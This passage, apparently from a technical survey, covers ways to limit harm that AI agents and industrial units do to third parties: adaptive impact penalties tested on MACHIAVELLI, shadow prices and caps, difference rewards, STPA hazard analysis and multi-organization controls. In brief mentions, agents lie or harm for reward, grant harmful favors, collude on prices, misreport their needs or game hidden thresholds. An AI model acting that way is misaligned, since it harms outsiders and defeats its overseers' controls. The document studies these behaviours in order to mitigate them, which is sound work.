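where λ₀ is the starting value and λ_max is high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline action. If λ₀ = 0 and λ_max = 0.8, the limit in this example is 19 percent after 100 steps and just under 11 percent after 1,000. The guarantee holds whatever situations the agent meets. But it assumes that the baseline action never does harm, that at least one overseer scores every other action differently from the baseline, and that the agent finds out after each step whether it did harm.

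They tested the method on two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which players can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for honesty, fairness, harm and similar concerns. The baseline was the available action with the fewest violations, so only avoidable violations counted. Each result is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

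| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violations stayed close to the targets in both games. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the 15 percent target cut violations by about two-fifths without reducing the reward. In *Pendragon Rising*, the same target reduced the reward by about a fifth. Sonnet 4.5 also labeled the violations and may have missed some, which the method would not have controlled.

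Overman and Bayati also compared their method with a fixed λ in a gridworld where wildlife is plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. In a 70-step run in each season, the adjustable penalty reduced harm from 88 to 61 in summer but raised it from 19 to 55 in winter. The researchers consider this the right trade-off, since the agent visited almost twice as many squares in winter. But total harm over the two runs rose slightly, from 107 to 116. In this test, λ responded to the number of harmful steps, not to how much harm each one did. The researchers acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is not well suited to preventing rare catastrophes.

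Other recent methods penalize or block particular kinds of action instead of measuring impact in general. *RLVP* (2026) trains agents with a reward for finishing the task and a separate penalty for breaking rules, such as changing something without reading it first. On simulated system administration and customer service tasks, this almost eliminated violations while success stayed high. On a harder benchmark, it cut harmful actions about sixfold, but the small model rarely solved those tasks with or without the penalty, so this result is weak evidence of how much the penalty would reduce a capable agent's success. Someone also has to write the rules, a step that general impact measures were meant to avoid.

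Some current systems address irreversible actions in simpler ways. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a system called POLAR blocks actions that are hard to reverse. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to tools, lets tool providers label their tools as read-only or destructive, but the labels are only advisory.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty in a setting closer to the refinery and its neighbors. AI agents asked each other for favors, some of which could harm an absent team. Penalizing harm to that team cut the share of risky favors that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. It also cut the share of favors that agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 percent, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same 7 percentage points. If both shares refer to the same requests, harmful favors fell from 34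 to 17 per hundred requests. About 3 of the 17 fewer harmful favors came from agents granting fewer favors, and the rest came from granting them more safely.

The researchers also tried giving agents automatic reports of the errors their changes had caused downstream. One version listed the files agents had recently edited, and another identified the exact code responsible. The results suggest that such reports can help agents keep granting favors while choosing safer ways to do so.

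## Limits, prices and objectives set for the whole system

A penalty on each agent's impact can miss harm that several agents do together. Other remedies address the neighbor's total loss. A designer can cap that loss, charge agents for causing it, or give them an objective that includes it.

### A charge and a cap in the opening model

In the opening model, each point of risk that the unit moves costs its neighbor m. Charging the unit m per point works like the impact penalty at λ = 1. The unit's cost then equals the total for both parties, so it moves 6 points when m = 0.4 and none when m = 1.5. Scoring the unit on that total leads to the same choices without any payment. The cooperative controllers in the simulated chemical plants worked this way. Separate owners can rarely rewrite each other's objectives, but a law or a contract can make one of them pay for the risk it moves.

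A cap limits the neighbor's loss directly. With m = 1.5 and a cap of 3, the unit can move at most 3/1.5 = 2 points. The total is then 10 − 2 + 0.2 + 3 = 11.2, which is far better than the 20 from a full transfer but still worse than the 10 with no transfer.

The cap's shadow price, the rate at which the unit's cost would fall if the cap rose slightly, shows that the cap is too loose. At s = 2, moving more saves the unit 1 per point and adds 2/10 in handling costs, a net gain of 0.8. Raising the cap by one point lets the unit move only 1/1.5 more points, so the shadow price is 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53. The neighbor loses a full point for each point the cap rises, so tightening the cap saves the neighbor more than it costs the unit.

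With m = 0.4, some transfer is worthwhile, and a cap can be too tight as well as too loose.

| Cap on the neighbor's loss | Points moved | Shadow price | Total for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0.63 | 8.31 |
| 2.4 | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.88 | 8.81 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 10 |

The best cap has a shadow price of 1, meaning that permitting one more point of loss benefits the unit exactly as much as it harms the neighbor.

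A charge equal to the shadow price has the same effect as the cap, as long as the designer knows m. If the designer thinks m is 0.4 when it is 1.5, a charge of 0.4 per point moved brings the total to 14.8, the same as an impact penalty that counts points instead of harm. A cap of 2.4 on the neighbor's loss limits the unit to 1.6 points and brings the total to 10.9. The cap does better only because someone measures the loss itself. A cap of 6 on the points moved would do no better than the charge.

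### Ten units and one neighbor

Ten units that each respect a cap of 3 can still shift a combined 30 onto one neighbor, so the limit has to apply to the sum. A coordinator could give each unit a tenth of the total, but if only one unit has a hazard to move in a given week, nine-tenths of the allowance goes unused. Dividing the allowance well seems to require knowing every unit's costs.

Dual decomposition avoids this by splitting one large problem into smaller ones that each unit can solve alone. The coordinator announces a price for each point of the neighbor's loss, and every unit decides how much to move at that price. The coordinator then adds up the loss and sets

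new price = old price + step × (total loss − cap),

with zero as the lowest allowed price. *Network Optimization in Dynamic Systems* (2024) describes the same procedure for a wireless network, in which an access point announces a price for bandwidth and raises it when users request more than the network can carry.

The table shows the procedure applied to ten units from the opening model, with m = 1.5, a total cap of 3 and a step of 0.002.

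| Round | Price | Each unit moves | Neighbor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 150 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 5.6 | 84 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 3.2 | 47 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.1 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 3.7 |

The price approaches 0.653, the shadow price of the total cap. The coordinator needs to know how much loss each unit causes, but not any unit's costs. While the price is still rising, the neighbor bears far more loss than the cap allows, so it is safer to run these rounds as a calculation before anyone acts.

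The size of the step also matters. With a step of 0.01, the price jumps to 1.47 after the first round, and no unit moves anything for the next 27 rounds. After that, the loss keeps swinging, at times to about twice the cap. *Distributed Large Scale Network Utility Maximization* (2009) shows that the prices converge if the step is small enough and each unit's benefit rises smoothly with diminishing returns. Even then, the coordinator has to find a new price whenever the units or the cap change, and the system can exceed the cap in the meantime.

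Units can also find the price without a coordinator. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) simulated buildings with batteries and solar panels that shared a limit on their average use of grid power. Each building kept its own copy of the price. It raised its copy when it used more than an equal share of the limit, then moved it toward the average of its neighbors' copies.

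With this averaging, the prices converged, and the buildings stayed within the limit and met their residents' demand. Without it, two buildings with double the normal demand pushed their own prices to the maximum. The group still stayed within the limit, but only by postponing some of its demand forever, which a check of grid use alone would not have revealed.

The method's operating costs were within 0.2 percent of those under central coordination, and it worked with as many as 1,000 buildings. However, it assumes that units affect one another only through the shared limit. That assumption fits buildings on a power line better than it fits a desalter and a wastewater plant.

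### The same price in reinforcement learning

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected cost below a limit. It trains on

reward − λ × cost,

and after each round of training, λ changes by the coordinator's rule, much like the adjustable penalty for language-model agents. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) applies this rule to a cost that several agents share. A system can also have several prices at once. *CLAUSE* (2025) uses three in an AI system that answers questions from a database of linked facts, for the amount of data it retrieves, the number of steps it takes and the amount of text it processes.

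*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tests the rule on a simulated producer that chooses between dirty and clean energy under a carbon budget. Adding the budget reduced the agent's earnings from 258 to 178 and its emissions from 99 to 28, which was within the limit. The multiplier, which is the learned carbon price, settled at 1.40, roughly in line with the exact shadow price of 1.20.

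The price can also swing up and down during training, and the cost swings with it. This happens because the rule accumulates past errors, like the integral action that makes a tank's outflow overshoot. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) uses the process engineers' solution, a controller that also responds to the size of the current error and how fast it is changing. This damped the swings and greatly reduced violations.

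Even so, the method doesn't guarantee that agents meet a limit. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, trained teams to win battles in the video game StarCraft while limiting their own casualties. Given the same amount of experience, none of the three methods they compared met a limit of zero casualties, and their own method met only 5 of the 12 looser limits. Setting a very high price on casualties didn't solve the problem, because when casualties counted five times as much as reward, the agents avoided combat and won no battles.

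Shmueli and Shperberg's agents train mostly in a simulator learned from experience, but the method sets the price from casualties in real games. If the simulator underestimated casualties, a price based on its predictions would be too low.

Shmueli and Shperberg's limit applies to the average cost per agent, which can hide one overloaded agent. If ten agents have an average cost of 3, one might have a cost of 30 and the rest zero. They note that limiting each agent individually would require a separate multiplier for each limit. An average over time can similarly hide a brief overload. The shared limit on grid power allows brief excesses if the long-run average stays low enough, which may be fine for a monthly energy budget but not for a line whose relay trips within a second.

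### Paying each agent for its own contribution

An objective that covers the whole system can be hard to learn from. If 100 agents all receive the team's score, one agent's good decision may coincide with several bad ones elsewhere, and the agent then learns to avoid it. Difference rewards filter out much of this noise. If G is the system's score, agent i receives

Dᵢ = G(with agent i) − G(without agent i).

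*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) gives a short proof that this reward stays aligned with the system's score. Agent i's actions cannot change the second term, so any action that raises Dᵢ raises G by the same amount.

They illustrate the problem with six drivers and two routes between a pair of towns. Each route has a narrow stretch, where the travel time is 10 times the number of drivers on it, and a wide stretch, where it is 50 plus the number of drivers. With three drivers on each route, everyone's travel time is 30 + 53 = 83. Then a shortcut opens that links the two narrow stretches and has a travel time of 10 plus the number of drivers using it.

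A driver who takes the shortcut pays 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 and saves 2. But the three drivers already on the second narrow stretch each pay 10 more, while the two left on the wide stretch each pay 1 less, so the other drivers pay 28 more in total. When every driver minimizes their own cost, they end up paying 92 each, compared with 83 before the new road opened.

With difference rewards, each driver instead minimizes the total cost with them on the road minus the total without them. The total is 498 if a driver keeps to the old route, 524 if they take the shortcut, and 393 if they stay at home. The difference is therefore 105 for the old route and 131 for the shortcut, so nobody takes the shortcut.

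Wolpert and Tumer also simulated computer networks in which routers chose paths for packets. When each router sent its packets by the lowest-cost path, average costs were up to 32 percent higher than with routers that learned from approximate difference rewards. However, about half of the learning routers' decisions came from an exact calculation that used the traffic on every router. Without that calculation, they did worse than the lowest-cost-path routers in the largest network.

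A more recent experiment, Moghaddasi's *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026), compares several rewards with the same learning method. It simulates eight firefighting agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft). The simulator can replay any step with the same random variation in the fire but without one agent's work, so it can calculate that agent's difference reward exactly. The score measures how much of the map burned and for how long, and lower is better.

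| What each agent receives | Burn score |
|---|---|
| The team's score | 26.6% |
| A local score for treating cells on or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Its difference reward | 20.9% |
| A neural network's estimate of its contribution | 27.0% |

Difference rewards outperformed each alternative in all eight pairs of runs. The local score also outperformed the team's shared score every time, so a reward perfectly aligned with the system can still train agents worse than a rough local measure does. The neural network did no better than the shared score. The networks Moghaddasi examined predicted the team's results well but made each action's contribution look 9 to 42 times larger than it was, an error that checking only the predictions would not have revealed.

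The exact version needs a simulator that can rewind, which few factories or supply chains have. It also replayed only one step, so agents got no credit for clearing a strip that stopped fire later. And if two agents treat the same cells in the same way, both receive zero, because removing either one changes nothing. Impact measures had the same difficulty with the three robots blocking a corridor.

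### Rewards for the parts of an AI pipeline

In an agent pipeline, removing one agent also changes what the later agents have to work with. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes one language model from a team and credits it with the change in the result. *COSAC* (2026) instead compares the result with what the team could expect given only the earlier agents' work, so later agents can respond normally to whatever the agent being evaluated does.

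The extra effort isn't always worthwhile. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a team in which several agents each examine one region of a scan and another writes the report. The researchers tried removing one regional agent at a time, but this gave the writing agent an incomplete set of findings that it would never see in use. They concluded that a single reward for the final report was enough. But *ASCT* (2026) reports that crediting individual steps raised a question-answering system's score from 0.565 to 0.615, while standard training on the final result left it almost unchanged. The score reflects both accuracy and the amount of text the system produced, and each figure for the trained systems averages only three runs.

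*Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) gives every component of an AI system a local reward that predicts how much the component's output will help the final result. To learn this reward, Optimas runs the system up to one component and samples two possible outputs from it. It then runs the rest of the system several times with each output and records which one led to better results. After enough of these comparisons, Optimas can use the reward to score new outputs without running the whole system.

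Optimas then improves one component at a time, by rewriting its instructions, retraining it or choosing a different model. It keeps a change only if the whole system does better on a small set of test cases. After each change it updates the local rewards, because a component that worked well with its old neighbor may not work well with the changed one.

| Task | Before optimization | Best other method | Optimas |
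|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Questions that need several sources | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Writing code | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 11.9 percent over the best alternative. That average omits stronger alternatives on two tasks, which were another training method in product recommendation and the original system in code writing. Including them lowers the average to about 10.6 percent. Optimas was still the only method that improved all five systems. Its local rewards ranked the better of two outputs higher 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent, no better than guessing, for a language model that judged outputs using a few examples.

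This approach addresses the failure in the clinical pipeline, where developers chose the first agent by a score that left out what the diagnosing agent needed. But like the controllers that compete for cooling water, Optimas can stop at a point where no change to a single component helps, even if changing two together would. Gaps in the final score also carry over to the local rewards aligned with it. On one task the local rewards came to favor short answers because the final score did, and they would leave out harm to outsiders if the final score did.

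### Finding out what to limit

Before setting a price or a cap, engineers need to know which interactions are dangerous. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to identify them. Many older methods start with the components that might break. STPA also covers accidents in which all the components work as designed but interact unsafely.

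The analysis has four steps, and the flow of brine from the refinery's desalter to its wastewater plant shows how they work. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as oil reaching the river, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as brine carrying more oil than the wastewater plant can remove.

Next they draw the control structure, which shows who can act on what, and with what information. The desalter's operators control the brine valve and see the salt content of the crude. The diagram may show that the operators have no reading of the oil in the brine and cannot tell how busy the wastewater plant is.

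The third step is to identify how each control action could be unsafe. Sending brine to the wastewater plant, for example, might be unsafe in the following ways.

| What the operators do | Why it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Don't send brine when they should | Water builds up and flows on with the crude |
| Send brine when they shouldn't | Oily brine reaches a plant that is already overloaded |
| Send it too early | The oil and water haven't separated yet |
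| Keep sending it for too long | The water layer runs out and oil follows it |

Finally, the analysts work out why someone might do each of these things. The operators might keep draining because a sensor misreads where the water ends, because the wastewater plant's warning arrives late, or because their bonus depends only on salt. Depending on the cause, the remedy might be a better sensor, a direct alarm, or a score that includes oil in the brine.

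STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so it can show that the refinery needs a limit on oil in the brine but not what the limit should be. It also depends on the diagram. If the analysts leave out the people who use the river, they may never look for harm to them.

An assume-guarantee contract turns the results into terms for each unit. It states what the unit must deliver and what it must receive from its surroundings to do so. The wastewater plant might have to discharge water with less than 10 milligrams of oil per liter, provided that it receives no more than 60 cubic meters of brine an hour, with no more than 200 milligrams of oil per liter. The desalter would then have to keep its brine within those limits, provided that the crude it receives is within certain limits too.

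Engineers can check such contracts against each other before building anything. They can also redesign a unit without analyzing the whole refinery again, as long as the new version still meets the old contract. But the check has to cover totals, because two desalters that each stay within a contract limit of 40 cubic meters an hour can still send 80 to a plant that can take only 60.

Promises also stop applying when their conditions aren't met. If an unusually difficult crude doesn't meet the desalter's requirements, the contract no longer limits the brine, just when the wastewater plant most needs protection. The engineers need a fallback, such as a holding tank. A margin also helps, but Spain's ride-through rules left some generators without one.

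### Agents that belong to different organizations

A refinery's owner can impose contracts on all of its units, but nobody has that power over AI agents from separate companies. In August 2026, the Australian government published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study of this problem by the Gradient Institute, a research organization. In it, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort systems of agents by how much governance the agents share, because this determines who can act.

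When one organization runs every agent, it can inspect, test and stop them all. When several organizations use a shared environment, such as an online marketplace, each controls only its own agents. Other controls require an agreement between the participants or must be built into the marketplace's software. The open internet has no common authority. An organization can restrict its own agents' actions, or let them deal only with agents that meet a voluntary standard. But the identity and reputation systems needed to check whether agents meet the standard aren't widely established, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' official summary, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026).

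The table gives examples for a shared environment.

| Problem | What one organization can do alone | What needs several parties |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exhaust a shared resource | Very little | Quotas or prices, joint tests, and automatic slowdowns when total use gets too high |
| An agent agrees to a deal that nobody approved | Require human approval of large deals | A cooling-off period before deals take effect |
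| Agents raise prices together | Monitor its own agents | Mandatory monitoring, and a check for matching price changes across all sellers |
| Many agents react to the same signal at once | Very little | Delays between decisions and transactions, and automatic pauses |
| Nobody can trace a failure from one company to the next | Keep records of its own agents | Shared identities and a log that no participant can secretly alter |

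Reid and colleagues explain that one company can't protect a shared resource by telling its agents to hold back, because other companies' agents take what is left. The problem is the same as with the overloaded server, except that no single owner can limit requests. Price-fixing is even harder to prevent, because the companies involved profit from the higher prices their customers pay. Each company has little reason to monitor its own agents unless the agreement requires it.

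Shared controls can create new targets. The study recommends hiding the exact level of use that triggers an automatic slowdown, so that agents can't stay just below it. This conflicts somewhat with publishing a price or cap, which works because every unit knows it in advance.

The study is an analytical framework that selects problems and controls from existing research and identifies who could apply the controls. It doesn't measure how much harm any control prevents. Reid and colleagues do cite research showing that some of the controls (monitoring, enforceable quotas and gradually increasing penalties) can prevent people from overusing shared resources. AI agents may respond differently, particularly if a penalty falls on their owner and doesn't affect what the agents do next.

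### False reports and narrow boundaries

Prices, caps and system scores rely on information that someone may have a reason to distort. *Efficient Network Sharing with Asymmetric Constraint Information* (2019) notes that dual decomposition solves the problem "when agents are obedient". A unit that pays according to its own reports can save money by reporting less than it moved. Reid and colleagues warn that agents competing for a shared resource may misstate how much they need.

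The neighbor can lie too. Suppose m is really 0.4, and for each point moved the unit pays the neighbor a charge equal to the m the neighbor reports. If the neighbor reports 0.7, the unit moves only 3 points and pays 2.1. The neighbor loses 1.2 from the move, so it gains 0.9 overall, but the total rises from 8.2 to 8.65. If the unit pays the charge to the state instead, the neighbor does best to report 1 or more. The unit then moves nothing, and the total is 10. Measuring the harm directly, where that is possible, removes this opportunity to lie.

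A well-set charge can do harm if the scheme's boundary is too narrow. With m = 1.5, a charge of 1.5 per point stops all transfers to the neighbor. But suppose the unit can also send the hazard to someone outside the scheme who loses 2 for each point. The unit then moves all 10 points there at no charge, and the total is 25 instead of the 20 it would have been without the scheme. US air rules had a similar gap, and regulated factories released more pollution into water. A system score fails in the same way because it covers only the outcomes its designer included.

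Wolpert and Tumer warn that a central coordinator can make a network brittle and hard to expand. If the coordinator stops working, units may keep using an outdated price, whereas a fixed limit on each unit stays in force. Neighbors can avoid depending on a coordinator by setting prices among themselves, but only as long as they keep exchanging those prices honestly.

### Bargaining instead of a rule

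Coase proposed handling an unknown m by letting the two parties bargain, since they know their own costs best. Suppose m = 0.4 and the unit is free to move all 10 points. Stopping at 6 would cost the unit 0.8 and save the neighbor 1.6, so any payment from the neighbor between those amounts makes both better off. If the neighbor instead has the right to refuse every transfer, the unit gains 4.2 by moving 6 points and can offer more than the neighbor's loss of 2.4. The parties settle on 6 points in both cases, and the party without the right pays the other.

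Parties that bargain can also find solutions that a regulator would miss. The neighbor might be able to install a filter for less than the unit would spend, and the two can share the savings. Buyback contracts between shops and suppliers are bargains of this kind.

The argument requires both parties to know who holds the right, understand what they stand to lose and trust that someone will enforce the deal. Bargaining must also be cheap. Suppose negotiations cost 1 point in total. If the unit is free to move everything, no deal is worth making, because stopping at 6 gains the two parties only 0.8. If the neighbor can refuse, a deal gains them 1.8 and they still make it, so the starting rights now affect how much risk moves. Coase recognized that bargaining is often expensive, and he discussed government regulation and decisions within a single firm as alternatives.

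Bargaining is also harder when many people share the loss. If the neighbor's loss falls on 100 households, each saves only 0.016 when the unit stops at 6 points, and each may wait for the others to pay. Future residents can't bargain at all. Paying a unit to stop can also encourage it to threaten harm it wouldn't otherwise have caused. Bargaining therefore suits two companies with a long-term contract much better than a factory and everyone downriver of it.
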